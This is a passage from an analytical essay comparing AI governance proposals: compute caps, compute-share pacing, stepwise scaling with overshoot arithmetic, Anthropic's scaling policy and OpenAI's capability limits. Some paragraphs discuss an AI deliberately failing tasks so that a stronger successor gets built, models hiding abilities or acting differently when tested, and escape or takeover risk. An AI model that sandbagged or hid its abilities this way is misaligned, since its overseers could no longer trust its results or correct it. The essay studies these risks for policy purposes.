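AI also improves through better algorithms, which a cap on computation does not stop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

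Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could make the cap too loose with little warning. A different approach to AI might need so little computation that the cap would never apply to it.

The agreement would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training a model across many distant sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so inspectors could track them through interviews and whistleblowers. They point to American law on nuclear weapons, under which some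 information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone outside the government.

They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as necessary. They seem right, given that they want the agreement to last for decades. With a threefold improvement each year, the fortyfold margin between their cap and Llama 3.1 405B would last a little over three years. But the ban loses much of a cap's simplicity. An inspector can count operations without understanding the model, whereas deciding whether a new method advances general intelligence requires expert judgement. Many methods also have more than one use. For example, a way to train a medical-imaging network on half as much data might work just as well for a language model.

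### Caps a thousandfold apart

Miotti (2023) had already proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which he wrote while at the AI company Conjecture. His draft treaty calls this limit the "Moratorium Threshold" and bans anything above it. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. Miotti describes both numbers as imperfect proxies, and the treaty's members would meet at least once a year to review them. His ban goes further than MIRI's by covering possession and use as well as training, so people would have to stop using any model above the limit, including existing ones.

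In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a limit a thousand times higher. He would set a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, and developers would have to report models that used more than 10^25 FLOP in total or ran at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. He would also cap an AI system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. This is a thousand times Bostrom's highest estimate for the human brain, and enough for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write about 120 million tokens a second. In practice, the speed limit would mainly restrict very large numbers of copies working together.

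| Proposal | Oversight begins | Training banned above | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Banned if the model is above the training cap |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP | Up to 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of older models) | Existing models allowed, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |

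None of these authors calculated D. The only reason Aguirre gives for 10^27 is that no system trained by March 2025 had used that much computation, and he says a better understanding of how capability grows with computation might justify a different number. Scher and colleagues also started from existing models, but set their cap below the amount of computation used to train them.

They chose differently because they want the cap to serve different purposes. Aguirre wants his to prevent a runaway process that ends in superintelligence. He concedes that it could still let through powerful and dangerous systems, which he would deal with through law. Developers of an AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove they were at fault. They would also need a licence, which would require evidence that the system was safe.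 Scher and colleagues do not think anyone, regulators included, knows how to make such a system safe, so their cap has to prevent anyone from building it. They also want to stop before AGI, because an AGI could take over AI research and quickly reach superintelligence. They are therefore trying to stay below a lower D than Aguirre is.

The two proposals also deal differently with improving algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a thousandfold difference equals a little over six years of progress. Aguirre expects that his cap may have to come down as algorithms improve, while Scher and colleagues set theirs low from the start to leave some room for improvement. Aguirre's cap would not have required any company to give up anything it was already doing when he published it, whereas MIRI's would have ended most of the work that the leading laboratories exist to do.

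The choice between the two caps depends on how far the licensing system can be trusted. If regulators can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, Aguirre's higher cap gives up fewer benefits for about the same protection. If they can't, his cap is probably too high, since he acknowledges that it may allow dangerous systems.

### Capping a share of a company's computation

A newer proposal tries to slow progress without setting a final limit, so it does not need a guess about D. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. From January 2027, that share could not exceed 15%. Larsen and Dean wrote the paper for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

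In their example, a company with no limit spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. To comply, it would have to cut capability research to less than a quarter of its 64% share. It could use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research. Capability research includes training more capable models, producing data for them, running experiments to improve algorithms, and safety work that makes models more capable as a side effect.

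Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion by one year. They say this delay is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to put a more durable policy in place. MIRI's agreement is one of the two policies they suggest.

A cap on a share also loosens as a company grows. The company in the example could comply, quadruple its stock of chips, and use nearly as much computation for capability research as it did before. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) recommends a hard cap on the total computation that companies put into research and development. That cap would not loosen as companies grow, but somebody would have to choose the total.

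The rule also depends on companies reporting their computing use honestly. In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. A company could cheat by renting chips elsewhere or by labelling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, one that reports 15% might really be using 21%.

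An earlier plan from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was meant to avoid this classification problem. It suggested that companies spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of its safety research, with few exceptions, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety research. The theory is that no company would label its best capability research as safety research if that meant giving it to competitors. This seems easier to enforce, though publishing the work could also help competitors who are not under the cap.

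### What people would lose

The most common objection to a low cap is that it would deprive people of AI's potential benefits. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (August 2026), Fist and Khan write that advances in AI could bring new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour, and that nobody should slow them down lightly. They still support preparing for a slowdown, in case automated AI research turns out to be as dangerous as some of the people doing it believe.

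Supporters of a cap reply that people would keep the AI they already have. 80,000 Hours argues that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using today's, which could still transform science and medicine. MIRI's proposed agreement would also allow exceptions for technologies such as medical tools and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

Aguirre adds that many of the most useful systems are narrow and need little computation. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-4. No system had used 10^27 FLOP when he wrote, so AlphaFold must have used less than 10^22 FLOP, and its developers would not have needed permission under MIRI's agreement. This suggests that the task level T for some scientific work is far below any of these caps,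 which is encouraging for the laboratory that wants to design antibiotics.

He admits that cures for many diseases would come later without AGI, and calls this "a real cost", but still thinks waiting is better because almost everyone would get the benefits eventually, while rushing could lose everything. This understates the harm of waiting, since people who die of a disease during a pause of several decades will not benefit from a later cure. A cap is justified only if the risk it removes is worse than those deaths. It probably is if the chance of extinction is 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues use, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably reject a cap.

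### Cheating, rivals and collapse

A worldwide cap is useful only if nearly everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because advanced chips are hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors. Under their proposal, inspectors could track new chips from these few factories to monitored data centres, and countries would have 120 days to find and register the chips they already own. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

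They concede that it would be hard to prove that a government was not hiding chips, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also recognise that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts.

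Better chips might make inspection easier. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview published by Nautilus in November 2026, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley described a plan that they and more than twenty other researchers had proposed the month before. Factories would make only chips that can run existing models but can't train new ones. The pause might last ten years. The supply of training chips would stop growing, but developers already own a great many. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about plans that track only new chips, arguing that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total.

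Because MIRI's agreement leaves existing chips in place, a country could also withdraw and quickly start training. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because people would want to go on using today's AI.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from July 2026, shows how badly this could go wrong under a different plan, in which the United States and China pause improvements to AI software from about 2030 but keep building chips. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project, which proposed the plan, estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times faster, so if the deal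 broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. MIRI's draft is less exposed to this risk, because the coalition could limit how many chips factories make each year.

Even without a stockpile, progress might speed up after a pause as developers use the ideas and chips that became available in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a reason to expect them to catch up only partly. Impressive new systems attract more researchers to the field, and a pause would stop that. But even a partial catch-up could cancel some of the delay if the cap were ended carelessly.

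Many Americans worry most about China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want every country to join. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. It concludes that under milder limits on computation, the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. That supports something like the 15% cap, but it doesn't show that one country could safely stop at 10^24 FLOP for decades, because a rival that kept going at any speed would eventually pass it.

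### Whether a lower cap could exclude only the safer systems

Even a cap that everyone obeys could do harm if it falls in Cogliati's hardware gap, where the only AGI people can build is a harmful one. Cogliati wrote *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* with MIRI's limits in mind. It notes that he, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the researcher Steve Byrnes have each estimated that a high-end personal computer, or something weaker, could probably run an AGI. If they are right, people could run one on far less than the 16 H100s that the agreement leaves unmonitored. Nobody knows whether they could run an ethical one on that hardware.

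One reader of the post replied that the amount of hardware needed for an ethical AGI can change. On MIRI's view, no amount is enough at present, because nobody knows how to make an AGI ethical on any machine. The reader also argued that if an ethical AGI now needs a thousand times as much hardware as a harmful one, and research into the inner workings of AI could reduce that to twice as much, a ban that gave researchers time to do this would be worth having. Cogliati answered that he meant the least hardware that could ever be enough with any technology, which he thinks of as a physical constant that may be impossible to determine. He agreed that things would be quite different once people knew how to create an ethical AGI.

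A cap can only keep out systems that somebody could otherwise build. While nobody knows how to build an ethical AGI, a higher cap lets people build more harmful systems, and they would build an ethical one only by luck. Once people know how, a low cap could exclude the systems worth having, and the coalition would need to raise it. MIRI's draft lets the coalition change the thresholds, and lists a strong record of solving alignment problems among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

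## Scaling up in steps until a task is solved

A low cap rules out every useful system between the cap and the dangerous level D. A developer with one job to do may not need a system close to D. It could build a small system and try it on the job, build a larger one if that fails, and stop at the first system that succeeds. That system would be at or a little above the task level T, and the developer would not have to estimate D.

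Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the reasoning for this approach in two short wiki articles. *Minimality principle* (2017) argues that for the first sufficiently advanced AI, "building a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous", so its makers should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from it. *Limited AGI* (2017) adds that an AI built for tasks of limited scope may need only limited cognitive powers. Both articles support using as little cognitive power as possible, and scaling up in steps is a way to find out how much the task needs.

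### The arithmetic of overshooting

Since T could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, it makes sense to multiply the resource by a fixed factor k after each failure instead of adding a fixed amount. Suppose the laboratory that wants to design antibiotics trains its first system with 10^22 FLOP and uses k = 4. Suppose also that T is 10^24 FLOP and D is 2 × 10^24, though the laboratory knows neither. The first four systems fail, the largest at 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The fifth succeeds at 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, but that is above D.

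If the laboratory had started at 5 × 10^21 FLOP instead, it would have first succeeded at 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below D. But it had no way of knowing in advance which starting point would lead to success below D.

The last system to fail is always below T, so the next one is below kT. The first success therefore falls in this range:

T ≤ final level < kT

If D is at least kT, the procedure is safe wherever the laboratory starts. If D is no higher than T, it always fails, because any system that can do the job is also dangerous. When D lies between T and kT, the result depends on luck. The laboratory doesn't know where its steps will fall in relation to T, so the final level is equally likely to be anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale. The safe part of the range runs from T to D and makes up ln(D/T)/ln k of the whole, which gives

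chance of overshooting = 1 − ln(D/T)/ln k

With k = 4 and D = 2T, the chance is 50%.

Smaller steps reduce this risk, but the laboratory has to pay for more failures. If the resource is training compute, each failed run costs 1/k as much as the run after it. Starting from far below T, all the runs together cost

1 + 1/k + 1/k² + … = k/(k − 1)

times as much as the last one. That is 1.33 times for k = 4 and 11 times for k = 1.1.

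This comparison understates the compute that large steps use, because they also tend to make the last run bigger than necessary. The final level averages (k − 1)/ln k times T, so all the runs together use k/ln k times T on average.

| Step factor k | Chance of overshooting if D = 1.2T | Chance of overshooting if D = 2T | Cost of all runs ÷ cost of last run | Average cost of all runs ÷ T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
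| 1.1 | 0% | 0% | 11 | 11.5 |
| 1.5 | 55% | 0% | 3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 74% | 0% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 87% | 50% | 1.33 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 92% | 70% | 1.11 | 4.3 |

A laboratory that quadruples the cap at each step uses as much computation on average as one that doubles it, but is more likely to overshoot. Steps much smaller than doubling reduce that risk further but use much more computation.

The calculation leaves out testing time. Starting from a thousandth of T, the laboratory would need about 5 increases at k = 4, about 10 at k = 2 and more than 70 at k = 1.1, and it would have to test the system after each one.

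The laboratory can follow this procedure without knowing D, but it can't know that the procedure is safe unless it has some reason to think that D is at least k times T. It therefore has to guess the ratio of D to T instead of D itself. The ratio may be easier to guess for a simple job, such as sorting post, which seems likely to need far less than a catastrophe would. It is much harder to guess for a job that calls for original science.

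### Where the assumptions can fail

The arithmetic assumes that every system below T fails and every system above it succeeds. In practice, a system above T might fail because of bad data or a mistake in the code. If the first system above T has an 80% chance of succeeding and k = 4, the laboratory has a one-in-five chance of moving on to a system between 4T and 16T. It can reduce this risk by trying again at the same size before building a bigger system. If ability jumps suddenly with scale, even a small overshoot could produce a system far too capable to control.

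The procedure also assumes that a system that fails the task is harmless, but T and D measure different things. A system that cannot design antibiotics might still be very good at breaking into computers. In that case D is below T, and the laboratory would pass D on the way to T, because it would respond to each failure by building a bigger system.

*Limited AGI* warns that good limits are harder to find than they seem, partly because an AI can often derive a particular ability from more general ones. *Bounded AI might be viable* is more optimistic and proposes a bound with several dimensions, which would leave a system capable enough for its job but too weak in certain abilities to be dangerous. Limiting hardware isn't selective enough to do this, so the laboratory would also have to control something else, such as the training data.

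An AI might also fail deliberately, as part of what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Scaling up in steps gives it a further reason to do so, because the developer responds to each failure by building a system with k times the resources. An AI that expected its larger successor to share its goals could fail in order to get that successor built. According to Yudkowsky, gaining cognitive power is useful for a great many goals, so an AI would not need unusual goals to want a more powerful successor.

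The procedure also assumes that the developer recognises success at once. An antibiotic, for example, needs years of trials before anyone knows that it works. During that time the laboratory can wait, rely on a quicker test that may be wrong, or build a larger system that it may not need. Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out a model's best performance, can also cause testers to miss a success. If they notice success only when a system has f times the resources it needs, the final level lies between fT and fkT. With f = 3 and k = 4, it could be almost 12T, so the procedure is sure to be safe only if D is at least 12T.

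### Moving on to a harder task

Even if all this goes well, the developer still has to stop scaling up. Once the laboratory has its antibiotic, it also has trained staff, many chips and a method that has just worked. Its investors will probably want to know what else the method can do. A harder task has a higher T, and the procedure is safe for that task only if D is at least k times the new T.

Suppose D is 10^27 FLOP, and the laboratory takes on four tasks that need 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. With k = 4, the first three are safe wherever it starts, since the third ends below 4 × 10^26. The fourth will end at or above D. By then the laboratory has succeeded three times without an accident and is probably more confident. So the procedure protects people only if somebody also limits which tasks the laboratory may attempt, and setting that limit again requires some idea of where D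 is.

Yudkowsky's version does have a natural stopping point. He thinks the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing later AGIs from destroying the world. If it succeeded, its makers would have no urgent reason to build a more powerful one. But stopping every other dangerous project is presumably much harder than designing an antibiotic, so a developer who sets that task accepts a much higher T, perhaps one above D. If the developer stops at the antibiotic instead, its rivals can carry on, which is the problem Bostrom saw with stunting.

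### Anthropic's fourfold steps

The closest real practice is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models at regular intervals as they grew, and to pause if its safety measures became inadequate for their abilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

Unlike the procedure above, the policy tests for signs of danger instead of success at a useful task. It also allows scaling to continue after a positive result, provided that Anthropic first has stronger safeguards in place.

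Anthropic sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its 2023 models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

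Anthropic would test a model for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months in case new tools or further training had improved it. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method uses the same number of operations as the old one but reaches a loss that would have taken the old one four times as many, effective compute has risen fourfold. Effective compute is therefore a better basis for a test schedule than a plain count of FLOP.

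Anthropic recognised that it might overshoot, because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time. So it designed the tests to give a positive result early, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between that point and the level of real concern.

Let W be the warning level, the effective compute at which a model first tests positive. With a test at every fourfold increase, the first positive result comes between W and 4W, just as the laboratory's first success comes between T and kT. If the level of concern is 6W, effective compute can still grow by at least half before reaching it. Anthropic wanted this room so that training could continue safely during the tests. In principle this is better than scaling up until a task is solved, because a developer can try to design a test with a low enough W, while nobody can choose the ratio of D to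 T.

After a positive result, Anthropic could continue training if the safeguards for the next level were ready. If they weren't, it had to pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to its parameters, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

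That last step would be too late for a system that could escape. But Anthropic didn't think an ASL-3 model could get past even simple security measures on its own, and worried mainly that somebody would steal it. People could therefore probably survive and correct an overshoot at this level, unlike the one in Bostrom's dilemma. Anthropic expected the tests to become less reliable at ASL-4, partly because a misaligned model might know enough to hide its abilities.

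### What the buffer assumed about the dangerous level

Placing a warning sign at a sixth of the dangerous level requires knowing roughly where that level is. The same policy states that it is "unclear how much scale-up would be required" before a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic could describe a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. But to measure the buffer, it also had to predict how much more effective compute would give that ability to a model that had just tested positive. Nobody had built a model with that ability, so Anthropic had to extrapolate from the trend in weaker ones.

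The overshooting formula shows how much the risk depends on this prediction. If the true buffer were only threefold, the chance of passing the level of concern before the first positive test would be 1 − ln 3/ln 4, or about 21%. With a twofold buffer, it would be 50%. These figures don't account for any training that continues during the tests.

The buffer also relied on danger coming from the abilities Anthropic was testing for, although Anthropic did not expect its tests to be comprehensive. Users or thieves might also get more out of a finished model than the testers had, so Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% as much as its training could bring out the dangerous abilities. This allowance is sensible, but the 1% is another estimate.

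A year later, Anthropic reported how well it had followed the policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. More importantly, it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not make confident predictions about the buffer with the techniques it had. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That may well have been right for the models of 2024, but Anthropic could not show that the buffer was as large as planned for at least one kind of danger.

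Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval but dropped the buffer. Testers would instead informally forecast how much a model might improve before the next full round of tests. The history of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

The 2024 version also extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of making the tests more thorough. A laboratory that tests more often than it can test well may miss what it is looking for. The formula for computing costs leaves out this drawback of small steps.

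Two other changes made the policy more cautious. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge could limit the next increase to less than fourfold. This makes sense because large steps save time when a model is far from danger, but small steps matter most close to it. Anthropic also reversed the burden of proof. If its staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, they would treat the model as having crossed it. This doesn't require anyone to know exactly where the threshold is, and it probably protects people better than a buffer of unknown size. But a developer may have to apply costly safeguards to a model that doesn't need them.

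### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic had difficulty telling whether its models had crossed the thresholds. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

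This is strong evidence against the assumption that a developer will recognise the right moment to stop. Anthropic had written its thresholds in advance, had good access to its own models and had spent more than two years improving the tests. Some useful tasks are easier to judge than the ability to help make a weapon. A laboratory can test a new antibiotic on bacteria, but it cannot safely test whether a model would help someone carry out a real attack.

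The same trouble arose outside biology. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling out that capability with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

The earlier policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The new version drops that commitment. Anthropic mainly argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

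Anthropic also changed the policy because the old one gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. A laboratory that had promised to stop at its first success would have the same problem, and could put off stopping by deciding that the antibiotic wasn't quite good enough.

Williams and Freund worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that the 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without similar ones. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That seems reasonable as a judgement of Anthropic, but it doesn't help anyone who was relying on developers to stop.

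Developers sometimes pause, as OpenAI briefly did over Astra. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when its policy does not require it to. But stopping at the first success would mean giving up larger models for good, which is much harder to accept than a pause of a few weeks to improve safeguards.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a regular report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or more dangerous than those it has already covered. A model's effective compute could grow more than fourfold between two regular reports, so whether Anthropic notices in time depends on its own judgement of when a model is different enough to need an extra analysis.

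The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. One is when all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The other is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. Anthropic would then wait until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A competitor could therefore end the delay by catching up, even if nobody had made the model any safer.

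## The case for limiting measured capability instead of hardware

Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test a model, but the test results determined which safeguards the model needed. Some researchers think all limits on AI should depend on results like these. People who worry that an AI could break into power grids or help somebody make a biological weapon should test whether it can, instead of counting the operations used to train it. Such a rule takes effect when a model shows a stated ability, called a capability threshold.

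The laboratory that wants to design antibiotics might prefer a limit on hacking ability to a hardware cap, because the limit would allow a large model that is excellent at chemistry but very poor at hacking. This would require somebody to measure the model's hacking ability in time.

### From computation to risk

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, concluded that the compute thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments relying on a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples is the model Falcon 180B, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year, using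 less than a twentieth of the parameters and about a fifth of the training compute.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker paid too little attention to what such thresholds are for. But they agree with her that compute is a very crude guide to risk, and they explain why with a chain:

training compute → loss → capability → risk

Loss tends to change with compute, and capability with loss, but neither link is perfect. Scaling laws relate compute to loss only as long as the patterns researchers have seen so far continue. The link between loss and capability is less regular. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others, performance has seemed to jump.

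How much risk a capability poses depends on the world outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI and how competent they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and accidents. For instance, the same hacking ability is less dangerous if defenders have already used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

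Small weaknesses in each link add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each quantity has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it and depends on nothing earlier in the chain. The correlation between compute and risk is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and the square of this number, about 26%, is the share of the variation in risk that differences in compute account for. Loss would account for about 41%, and capability for 64%. The 0.8 is invented, but with any correlation below 1, a measurement nearer the end of the chain is a better guide. Even a perfect measurement of capability would leave some of the risk unexplained, because it would not include anything about the attackers or the defences.

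### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler still want regulators to use compute, mainly because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. Regulators can check the figure with the company that supplies the chips, without seeing the model's code or data. Cheating is also difficult, because using less compute with a given training method generally produces a less capable model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

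They conclude that a compute threshold should select models for scrutiny, and that tests should then determine which safety measures each model needs. More generally, they argue that a crude measure should trigger only light requirements that can later be lifted, and that burdensome or permanent ones need a better measure. For example, a developer might have to protect any model above the threshold against theft, but could relax the security if tests showed that the model was harmless.

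Other regulators already use filters like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency makes a full assessment of a contaminant only if its concentration is above a set level. The European Union requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. That threshold determines which platforms must do the assessment, and presumably nobody regards it as the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

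The EU's AI Act treats compute in much the same way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category.

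In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some states have adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models above it and requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses this threshold.

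These laws use their thresholds only to choose which models to examine, whereas MIRI's treaty would forbid anyone to train a model above its threshold. Regulators can therefore more easily tolerate not knowing the dangerous level D, because mistakes about the number do much less harm. If a filter is too low, some companies do unnecessary tests and paperwork, but if a cap is too low, people lose the system altogether.

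A filter set too high can still miss a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler describe three possible ranges for the threshold, using 2024 figures, but don't claim that danger begins at any of them. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP or more would apply only to models larger than any that existed, whose abilities were the hardest to predict. One between 10^25 and 10^26 would include the leading models of the time, as the EU's does. One between 10^24 and 10^25 would give a margin of safety, but would probably burden many developers whose models later turned out to be harmless.

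Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability when developers improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements, which include further training and better prompting, can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. These improvements usually add only about 1% to the compute actually used. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and then makes improvements equivalent to 20 times the training compute, the model will perform like one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its recorded total will be only 8.08 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the threshold.

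Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute from the main training run, because developers improve a model many times and regulators could not keep remeasuring it. They suggest compensating by setting the threshold about ten times lower. That was reasonable in 2024, but less so now that companies spend heavily on reinforcement learning (training by reward) after the main run. The EU's approach of adding later training to the total seems better, although it still won't detect an improvement that uses little compute but has a large effect.

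Specialised models are another gap in compute thresholds. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense. AI tools for specific biological tasks need about a hundredth as much computation as general-purpose models, so many groups can afford to train them, and data quality matters more for them than for language models. A threshold high enough to exempt university laboratories could miss a model that is dangerous because it is very good at one thing.

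### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a stricter proposal than a filter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would continue to build smarter AI in the meantime.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues people could lose control even of an AI with perfectly good aims if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would move as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before a model passed a limit, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

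Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This cleverly avoids having to know D. Developers can't safely find out when a model becomes able to cause a catastrophe, but they can plant bad behaviour in a model and see whether their monitors catch it. But the level at which monitoring fails could be above or below D. A model could also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

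To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI would use perplexity together with other tests. The idea comes from an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token:

perplexity = e^loss

where e is about 2.718. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of 7.4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If further training reduces the loss to 1.9, the perplexity falls to 6.7. The unit of loss here is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.

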